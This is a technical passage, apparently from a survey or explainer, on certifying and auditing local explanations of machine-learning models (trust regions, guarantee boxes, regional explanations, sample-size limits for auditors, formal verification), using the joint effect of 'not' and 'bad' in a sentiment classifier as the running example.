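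The simplest method spreads the points uniformly. A second picks random centres and samples around each one, using more centres and fewer points per centre as it goes. A third, adaptive version also drops the half of the centres whose neighbours had the highest fidelity, then samples more densely around the rest. This concentrates the model runs where a failure seems most likely.

Since no finite sample can check every point, the guarantee is probabilistic. Let q* be the lowest fidelity in the cube and q̂ the lowest in the sample. With uniform sampling,

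P(q̂ − q* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the sampled region with fidelity no higher than q* + ε. The bound holds because all Q points miss that part of the region with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). If the bad part fills 1 per cent of the region, 1,000 points miss it with a probability below 0.005 per cent. If it fills 0.01 per cent, they miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

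F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, using θ or the lowest observed value in place of q*. The estimate is therefore least reliable when it matters most, because the sampled fidelities can't reveal a small region where the explanation fails if no sample point lands in it.

One test of Ecertify used an artificial function of d features, for which the correct half-width of the cube is 1/d. With 1,000 features and 10,000 points per test, all three versions of Ecertify came within about 10 per cent of the correct value, in 0.6 to 14 seconds. An existing optimisation method adapted to the task took 289 seconds. With 10 features, one version of Ecertify gave an average half-width of 0.117 instead of 0.1, so some certified cubes included points where the explanation fails.

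On real images and tables, LIME's explanations usually had much larger regions than SHAP's, but LIME's fidelity was sometimes below 0.75 even at the input it was explaining, which left no region at all. On a credit dataset with 23 features, reusing LIME explanations within their regions avoided 80 per cent of the model runs. But Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an input as covered if the top 60 per cent of its features, as ranked by LIME, were inside the region, even if the rest were not.

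Certified explanations shared 85 per cent of their top five features with new explanations computed for other inputs inside the region, and 77 per cent with those computed for inputs outside it. The rank correlation across all features was 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. These differences are larger than the standard errors but fairly small, so the edge of the region doesn't mark a sharp change in LIME's explanations.

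### Boxes with separate limits for each feature

A cube has the same width for every feature, so one sensitive feature limits the range of all the others. Suppose there are ten features between −1 and 1, x₀ is at zero, and an explanation fails only when feature 3 exceeds 0.2. The largest cube centred on x₀ in which the explanation holds has a half-width of 0.2 and fills 0.2¹⁰ of the space, about one ten-millionth. A box that limits feature 3 to values up to 0.2 and leaves the other nine free fills 60 per cent of the space.

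*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) gives a method for finding such boxes. The surrogate must be close enough to the model in at least 99 per cent of the box, with 99 per cent confidence. To check a box, the method draws random points and accepts the box only if the surrogate is close enough at every one. A single test needs 459 points, because a box where the surrogate fails at 1 per cent of points would pass with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1 per cent. The search tests many boxes, so the method makes each successive test stricter to keep the total chance of error below 1 per cent.

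The paper proves that finding the largest box, even approximately, can require a number of model runs that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Its algorithm therefore looks for a large box, not necessarily the largest. It finds an interval for each feature alone, then combines features step by step, searching only within the limits already found.

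On a cancer dataset with 30 features, the average base-10 logarithm of the box's volume was 20.9, compared with 6.2 for a simpler method that widens a box one side at a time. On artificial clusters with ten features, the box captured 53 per cent of the cluster around the explained input, compared with 14 per cent for the simpler method and 0.5 per cent for a ball. Volume is weaker evidence of usefulness than the share of the cluster captured, since a huge box can contain few real inputs.

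Another of their experiments is more relevant to finding the feature that separates two groups. They gave a linear surrogate zero weight for one feature and compared it with two models, one that used the feature and one that didn't. The box was much shorter along that feature when the model used it. A short side therefore shows which feature the explanation fails to account for. If the box for an interaction is short along only one feature, that feature is the first place to look for the cause of a reversal.

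### Certifying the sign of an interaction

A surrogate with high fidelity can still get the sign of the model's interaction wrong. At a fidelity of 0.75, each output can be wrong by 0.25. A second difference combines four outputs, so its error can reach 1. If the surrogate's second difference is +0.4, the model's could be as low as −0.6. Each of the four errors would have to be below 0.1 to rule out a change of sign.

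It is simpler to change the quality measure. Ecertify accepts any measure in which higher values are better, so the researcher can use

q(x) = s · Δᵢⱼ(x),

where Δᵢⱼ(x) is the second difference in the context of x, and s is +1 if the claimed sign is positive and −1 if it is negative. The threshold θ can be zero, or a small positive number to exclude negligible effects. Each point then takes four runs of the model instead of one. For numerical features, the researcher should keep the pair's own values fixed, so that the region describes only the contexts in which the sign holds.

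The adaptive search needs the size of the effect as well as its sign. If q were 1 for the right sign and 0 for the wrong one, every centre would score the same until the search found a failure, leaving no basis for dropping half of them. The test for guarantee regions needs only a yes or no at each point, so the researcher can check whether s · Δᵢⱼ(x) exceeds θ.

Cubes work poorly for words because a word is either present or absent. A cube with a half-width below 1 contains only the original review, and one with a half-width of 1 contains every version made by adding or removing the listed words. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in the internal space of an autoencoder, where distances vary continuously, but nobody could read the resulting region as a list of words. For reviews, a rule such as "no word for boring" is easier to find and use.

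### Dividing all the inputs into regions

Trust regions and guarantee regions start from one input. Other methods divide the whole input space into parts where the model behaves more simply. This can reveal that a feature nobody thought to consider separates the parts.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) groups inputs by which features matter for them. Its method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and another without feature j, then measures how much worse the second model's prediction is for each input. Repeating this for every feature gives each input a list of importance scores. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar lists, and the average scores in a group become the explanation for its members. A new input joins the group whose members are closest to it in the original features.

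One artificial function used to test R-LOCO equals x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most zero and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. A decision tree trained to predict the groups that R-LOCO found split first on the sign of x₆, which correctly separates the two regions. When the inputs were clustered by their original values instead, the tree split first on features that don't define the regions.

Amoukou and Brunel also measured how many of the locally important features each method ranked at the top, averaged over 50 runs:

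| Function within each region | R-LOCO | R-LOCO given the true regions | Local Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 100% | 41% | 53% |
| Curved | 86% | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| Products of two features | 67% | 94% | 44% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best on all three functions, but its lead was smallest on the one with interactions. Judging by the column for the true regions, most of its errors on that function seem to have come from the grouping. All three functions suit the method because each is made of separate regions with abrupt boundaries.

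R-LOCO can miss the kind of reversal that matters for "not" and "bad", because its importance scores have no sign. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that equals x₂ when x₁ is at least zero and −x₂ otherwise. Both features have an importance of x₂² in both regions, so the scores can't be used to tell the regions apart. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in output when a feature is left out, which they claim makes the regions easy to distinguish.

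But if x₂ is spread evenly around zero, the signed changes have the same problem. They equal the output, which is 0.5 both when x₁ is positive and x₂ is 0.5 and when x₁ is negative and x₂ is −0.5. The effect of raising x₂ by a fixed amount does separate the regions, since it is positive in one and negative in the other. A version of R-LOCO adapted to interactions should likewise group inputs by their signed second differences.

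The GRANITE method (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) deals with interactions directly by comparing two versions of a feature's effect. The pure effect averages over all the other features, while the full effect keeps them at their actual values. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is a weighted sum of the interactions that include the feature, so interactions matter little in regions where the two effects agree.

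In one example, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. After a split on x₂, both effects are 3x₁ in the region where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ in the region where x₂ = −1.

GRANITE finds its regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries up to 40 split points for each feature, calculates the disagreement between the two versions on each side, and keeps the best split. It then removes splits that reduce the disagreement too little. The tree can also be set to minimise only interactions among three or more features. This is the right setting for the claim about "not" and "bad", because a pair's effect varies between contexts only when the pair belongs to a larger interaction.

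Herbinger and colleagues tried GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals, using ten features of time and weather. Minimising all interactions produced three regions, divided by hour and by whether it was a working day. When they minimised only the larger interactions, separating working days from days off was enough. Hour and temperature still interacted in each region, but differently. Warm weather mattered more in the afternoon on days off and at commuting times on working days.

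For a boosted-tree model, one level of splits left 30 per cent of the original disagreement, two levels left 12 per cent and three left 4 per cent. A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. These figures measure disagreement over all features, so a region with 4 per cent left could still contain a weak interaction between two features whose sign often changes.

The method works best when effects change abruptly. If the effect of one feature changes smoothly with another, the tree may need many narrow regions to approximate it, and a long list of regions is hard to use. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so Herbinger and colleagues used samples of about 1,000.

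### Regions that fit noise

A search over many possible splits will find some that look good by chance. Suppose the sign has nothing to do with the context and is positive 70 per cent of the time everywhere. For groups of 66 and 34 reviews, the difference between their shares of positive signs has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The best of 200 unrelated splits would typically show a difference of about 27 points, for example 79 per cent in one group and 52 per cent in the other. The difference of 75 points in the example is far too large to explain by chance in such a search.

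Small regions are more likely to show agreement by chance, as are pairs that occur in only a few reviews. Among 200 groups of ten reviews, five or six groups would agree perfectly by chance. A tree with several levels of splits produces many small groups, so the region with the strongest agreement is often the least reliable.

As with candidate pairs from a search, the remedy is to test the rule on fresh inputs. Herbinger and colleagues did this for the bicycle data: they chose the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. For "not" and "bad", the researcher writes down the full list of words for boring, draws 300 new reviews that contain the pair, and computes the second difference in each. The results might look like this:

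| | Share of new reviews | Positive in the first 100 | Positive in the 300 new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word for boring | 67% | 95% (63 of 66) | 94% (188 of 200) |
| At least one | 33% | about 20% (7 of 34) | 27% (27 of 100) |
| All reviews | 100% | 70% | 72% |

Both groups have moved slightly towards the average, as expected when a search picks the best split. With 12 exceptions in 200 reviews, the upper limit on the exception rate is just under 10 per cent, so the new data support the claim that the explanation holds for at least 90 per cent of reviews without a word for boring. The first sample could not have supported this claim even if the rule had been fixed beforehand, because its upper limit was 11.3 per cent.

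When no fresh inputs are available, the researcher can shuffle the signs among the reviews, rerun the whole search, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the best split of the shuffled data is often as good as the best split of the real data, the region is probably noise. This tests whether the pattern could be due to chance, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of agreement inside the region.

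If the exceptions among the new reviews suggest adding "slow" to the list of words, the revised rule needs to be tested on another fresh sample. The sampling plan for "not" and "bad" leaves about 2,100 untested reviews, enough for several rounds of testing.

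## What a finite check cannot show

A single review in which "not" and "bad" have a negative joint effect refutes the claim that the effect is always positive, but no number of positive results can prove that claim. This is why Tsang and colleagues say that Mahé provides evidence of context-free interactions, not proof. A claim that the effect is positive in at least 90 per cent of reviews allows exceptions, so a random sample can support it to a stated level of confidence.

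If the effect reverses in one review in 10,000, the chance that 300 random reviews include no reversal is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97 per cent. A researcher would need about 30,000 reviews for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one reversal. Whether such rare reversals matter depends on how people use the model. A website that runs it on a million reviews containing the pair would get about 100 reversals.

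Researchers also can't be certain about untested reviews from the tested ones unless they know something about the model itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model might be, then remove those that would give a different prediction or explanation at the chosen input. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

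If the model could be any differentiable function, an explanation that gives its slopes at one input is never informative. Bending a function in a tiny area around the input can give it those slopes without changing its values at a finite set of other inputs. For a model that must be linear, though, the prediction and the slopes determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP and Anchors, which are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

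These results cover the worst case and apply to tabular data. A trained sentiment classifier is not an arbitrary function, and training may favour rules that apply widely. But that is an assumption about the model, and 300 positive results don't prove it.

### When the inputs are not a random sample

The exception rate in a random sample applies only to inputs produced the same way as the sample. Someone who wants the classifier to misread a review can try many wordings and submit only one that reverses the effect. If one wording in 10,000 reverses it, finding one takes about 10,000 attempts on average, and every review that person submits can then be an exception. The researcher can run the same kind of search before releasing the model. Finding a reversal would disprove the universal claim, but finding none would not prove it, because a better search might still succeed.

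The rate can also change without a deliberate attack. In the invented test of 300 new reviews, a third had a word meaning "boring", and the effect was positive in 72 per cent of all the reviews. On a website where two thirds of reviews have such a word, the rate would fall to 49 per cent for the same model.

A researcher who knows how common each kind of review is on the new website can reweight the results. If the researcher knows only that no kind is more than five times as common on the website as in the test data, the exception rate can be at most five times as high, so an upper limit of 1 per cent would become 5 per cent. Neither calculation works for kinds of review that never occur in the test data.

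### How much data an outside auditor needs

People outside a company often cannot run its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders can still check the explanations they receive. In its example, a company uses a classifier to screen job applications. The company controls both the classifier and the explanation method, so it could give false explanations that make its decisions look fair. The applicants, or an auditor acting for them, can pool the decisions and explanations and look for contradictions.

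Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region that contains x, and gₓ is a simple classifier meant to imitate f there. For Anchors on tabular data, the region is a box and gₓ gives the same answer everywhere in it. For gradient-based methods, the region is roughly a small ball and gₓ is linear. If x′ is a random input from the data, then

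local loss = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ)

local mass = P(x′ is in Rₓ).

An explanation can have a low local loss without being useful. If the region contains only x, the loss is zero, but the explanation just repeats the decision. The auditor estimates the share of inputs whose local loss is at least a chosen threshold γ.

To measure the loss in a region, the auditor needs decisions on several inputs inside it. If the smallest local mass is λ, only one input in 1/λ falls in the smallest region on average. An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, each with only a few inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out as a general solution by constructing classifiers for which a few inputs per region reveal nothing useful. For any auditing method, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time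 if the number of inputs is no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances for error in the estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

They also describe an audit that works when the regions are large enough. It splits the inputs into two sets and uses one set to check the explanations given for the other. It needs at most about

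1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two tolerances. This also grows as 1/λ, so the size of the smallest region largely determines how much data the auditor needs.

An example with three concentric spheres in d dimensions shows how small a region can be. A third of the data lies on each sphere. The classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. The explanation at a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around that point and a linear classifier. A large ball includes curved parts of the spheres that no flat boundary can separate, and a ball small enough to avoid this contains very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

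With 10 dimensions, this mass is 1/19,683, so an auditor would need nearly 20,000 inputs to expect one in the ball. With 20 dimensions, the auditor would need over a billion.

The two general bounds on sample size are far apart in practice. For a local mass of 1/19,683, a tolerance of 0.01 and the constants in the proof, the lower bound shows only that three or fewer inputs are too few. With the same tolerance and γ = 0.1, the upper bound is around 20 billion inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorems therefore show how the required sample grows as regions shrink, but they don't determine how many inputs a particular audit needs.

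For film reviews, the size of the region depends on the explanation. The rule about "not" and "bad" without a word for boring covers about 6 per cent of all reviews, so an auditor could get about 100 test cases from 1,700 random reviews. A neighbourhood of 16 edits around one short review might contain only one in a million natural reviews, so an ordinary sample would give the auditor almost no data on it.

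These theorems apply to an auditor who sees only sampled inputs and their decisions and explanations, and cannot query the model. They don't cover methods based on Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a local classifier. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a different obstacle for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, so they depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

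The model f(x) = x² − x outputs 0 at the input x = 1 and 2 at the baseline x = −1, so its only feature must get a score of −2. Yet raising x slightly from 1 raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible model classes, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, so no rule based on the score alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. In their experiments with neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output.

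They recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on the relevant changes. Computing a second difference directly does both for the question of how two words act together in a given review.

### What access to the model leaves unsolved

An auditor who can run the model can create inputs inside a region instead of waiting for them to occur. About 740 random inputs are enough to estimate the local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however small the local mass. But the estimate is correct only if these inputs are distributed like real inputs in that region.

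Li and colleagues warn that changing features independently can produce mostly inputs that are irrelevant to the model's task, where its behaviour may be erratic. An explanation can then fit this behaviour at the expense of accuracy on real inputs. They propose measuring how well explanations computed at points near a real input predict the model's output on that input.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the unknown proportions can be a problem even for someone who knows the model completely. In its setting, every input has a yes-or-no label and a neighbourhood, and the task is to estimate the share of yes labels in each neighbourhood. For film reviews, the label could be whether the second difference of "not" and "bad" is positive.

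A finite sample is provably enough exactly when two numbers are finite. Each number is the size of the largest set of inputs that meets a condition on labels and in which no input lies in another's neighbourhood. For the first number, the possible models must be able to produce every combination of labels on the set. For the second, some possible model must give every input in the set a neighbour with the opposite label. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the sum of the two numbers.

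If the auditor knows the model, the number based on combinations of labels is zero, but the number based on opposite neighbours can still be large. Suppose a neighbourhood contains two reviews, one with a positive effect and one with a negative. Running the model reveals both signs, but the positive share could be 1 per cent or 99 per cent, depending on how often people write each review. With many separate neighbourhoods like this, the auditor needs data on each.

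A single figure for all film reviews is much easier to estimate than a separate one for each review's surroundings, because every review then has the same neighbourhood and the sample size doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. A few hundred reviews can therefore support a claim about 90 per cent of the population, but cannot give a reliable figure for the surroundings of every review. Bressan and colleagues leave other local classifiers, such as linear ones, for future work, but their results apply directly to audits of Anchors.

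### Errors that repeat at every input

Even a perfect sample cannot correct a faulty measurement. Mahé's detector can identify the wrong interactions, and calculating interactions directly can also give misleading results if the masked texts are unnatural.

Suppose a classifier simply adds up word scores, with 0.3 for one word and 0.4 for another. It also subtracts 0.5 from any text with two or more underscores, perhaps because such texts were usually negative in the training data. A researcher who replaces hidden words with underscores gets these outputs:

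| Words present | Underscores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | −0.5 |
| one word | 1 | 0.3 |
| the other word | 1 | 0.4 |
| both | 0 | 0.7 |

The second difference is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.5, although the words don't interact in any normal review. The same false effect would appear for every pair in every review that doesn't already contain underscores. Sign agreement would be 100 per cent at every distance, and more tests would only make the researcher more confident. A comparison with random pairs would expose this error because all pairs would have the same effect. It might not expose an error specific to "not", for example if hiding that word tends to produce ungrammatical text.

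*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that a surrogate can be accurate on average over its neighbourhood but wrong on the variants that keep the features named in the explanation. If those variants make up a fifth of the neighbourhood, an average error of 0.02 could mean an error of 0.10 on them and none elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, however, a small average error usually meant that the explanation was also accurate on those variants.

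Some methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their local explanations to the same data sample. Li and colleagues note that these explanations can overfit the sample, so a chance pattern in it could affect explanations at many inputs. Their guarantee for new data weakens when the neighbourhoods are smaller and overlap less.

A second method helps only if it doesn't share the suspected fault. Mahé and a direct calculation could agree because both replace words with underscores. A better check computes the second difference with underscores, with the words deleted, and with replacements from a language model. If all three give a positive sign, the underscores are unlikely to be its cause.

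If they disagree, a standard score for the quality of explanations may not show which is right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "superb, not bad" a score of 0.95, and one explanation names "superb" while another names "not". These are invented scores for the reduced texts:

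| Word named | Score with only that word | Score without that word |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.20 | 0.30 |

"Superb" ranks highest on the sufficiency criterion because that word alone nearly preserves the score, while "not" ranks highest on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score most. The rankings differ because "not" interacts with "bad" and matters mainly through its effect on that word.

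Testing the method on a model with known interactions avoids this problem. Carmichael and Scheirer (*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, 2023) generated 2,000 artificial models as sums of known terms, some of which involved several features. They compared the true contributions with those computed by five explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the size of the interacting groups. SHAP was the most accurate overall.

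They also tested models trained on real data. The methods whose scores best reproduced a model's predictions were not always those that best recovered its true contributions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of dataset and model. But their comparison can't show whether a method detects interactions, because when a model had a joint term for two features, they compared that term with the sum of the two features' separate scores.

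Tsang and colleagues tested detection more directly by training models on four artificial ten-feature functions, each with exactly one interaction, and checking whether Mahé ranked that interaction first. Finding one interaction is easier than finding several overlapping groups in a sentence. The trained models may also have learned slightly different functions from the ones that generated their data.

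For "not" and "bad", the researcher could write a simple scoring program and run the entire test on it. The program adds up word scores, adds 1.5 when "not" comes before "bad", and subtracts 2 from that bonus when "bland" is also present. No other words interact. A sound method should detect a positive interaction without "bland", a negative one with it, and none between words such as "film" and "long". A method that fails this test has a fault that more reviews would not fix, though one that passes may still fail on a neural network.

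### Claims that allow a proof

Some models have a structure simple enough to settle a claim about all inputs. In an additive model with explicit interaction terms, the output is

f(x) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If a model has no terms for groups larger than pairs, the second difference of two features depends only on their joint term, so one calculation gives the answer for every context. If it does have such terms, the researcher can calculate the worst case. Suppose the joint effect of "not" and "bad" is 1.5, and two other words can change it by −0.4 and −0.6 through three-word terms. The effect is then at least 0.5, and therefore positive, in every context. Additive classifiers often add up log odds, and a proof about log odds would not extend to probabilities.

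When a model has few possible inputs, testing all of them can prove whether an interaction holds across the model. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares with three possible states each, so a computer can run a network on all 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns, including ones that cannot occur in a game. A decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions uses at most seven features, so there are at most 128 combinations to check. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁶⁴ texts of 16 words, which is too many to test.

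Formal verification can sometimes prove a claim about a small neural network without running it on every input. To test whether an interaction is positive in every context, a solver uses four copies of the network, one for each output in the second difference, with the same context in all four. It then searches for a context in which the second difference is zero or negative. If the search finishes, it either finds such a context or proves that none exists.

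A solver can find the lowest second difference for a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Once the solver fixes which units are active, every output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard methods can find the lowest second difference for that pattern. The calculation uses four copies of the network, so even a network with only 20 such units has up to 2⁸⁰ patterns. Solvers can discard many patterns at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

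A cheaper approach calculates a range that is certain to contain each output. Suppose these are the ranges over all permitted contexts:

| Words present | Lowest possible output | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "bad" | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The second difference must be at least 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, so it is always positive. If the calculated ranges were wider, the lower limit might be negative even though no reversal exists, and the result would be inconclusive.

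Either kind of proof requires an exact definition of the permitted inputs. A claim about every string of words would include strings that nobody would write, and a reversal in "bland the not not bad" would refute it but reveal little about film reviews. Excluding such strings would require a formal definition of a natural review, which nobody has.

A researcher can define the inputs as all masked versions of one review. In a 16-word review that contains "not" and "bad", the other 14 words can be present or hidden in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways. Each of these contexts takes four runs of the model, so 65,536 runs would prove whether the joint effect is positive in all of them, but only for that review.
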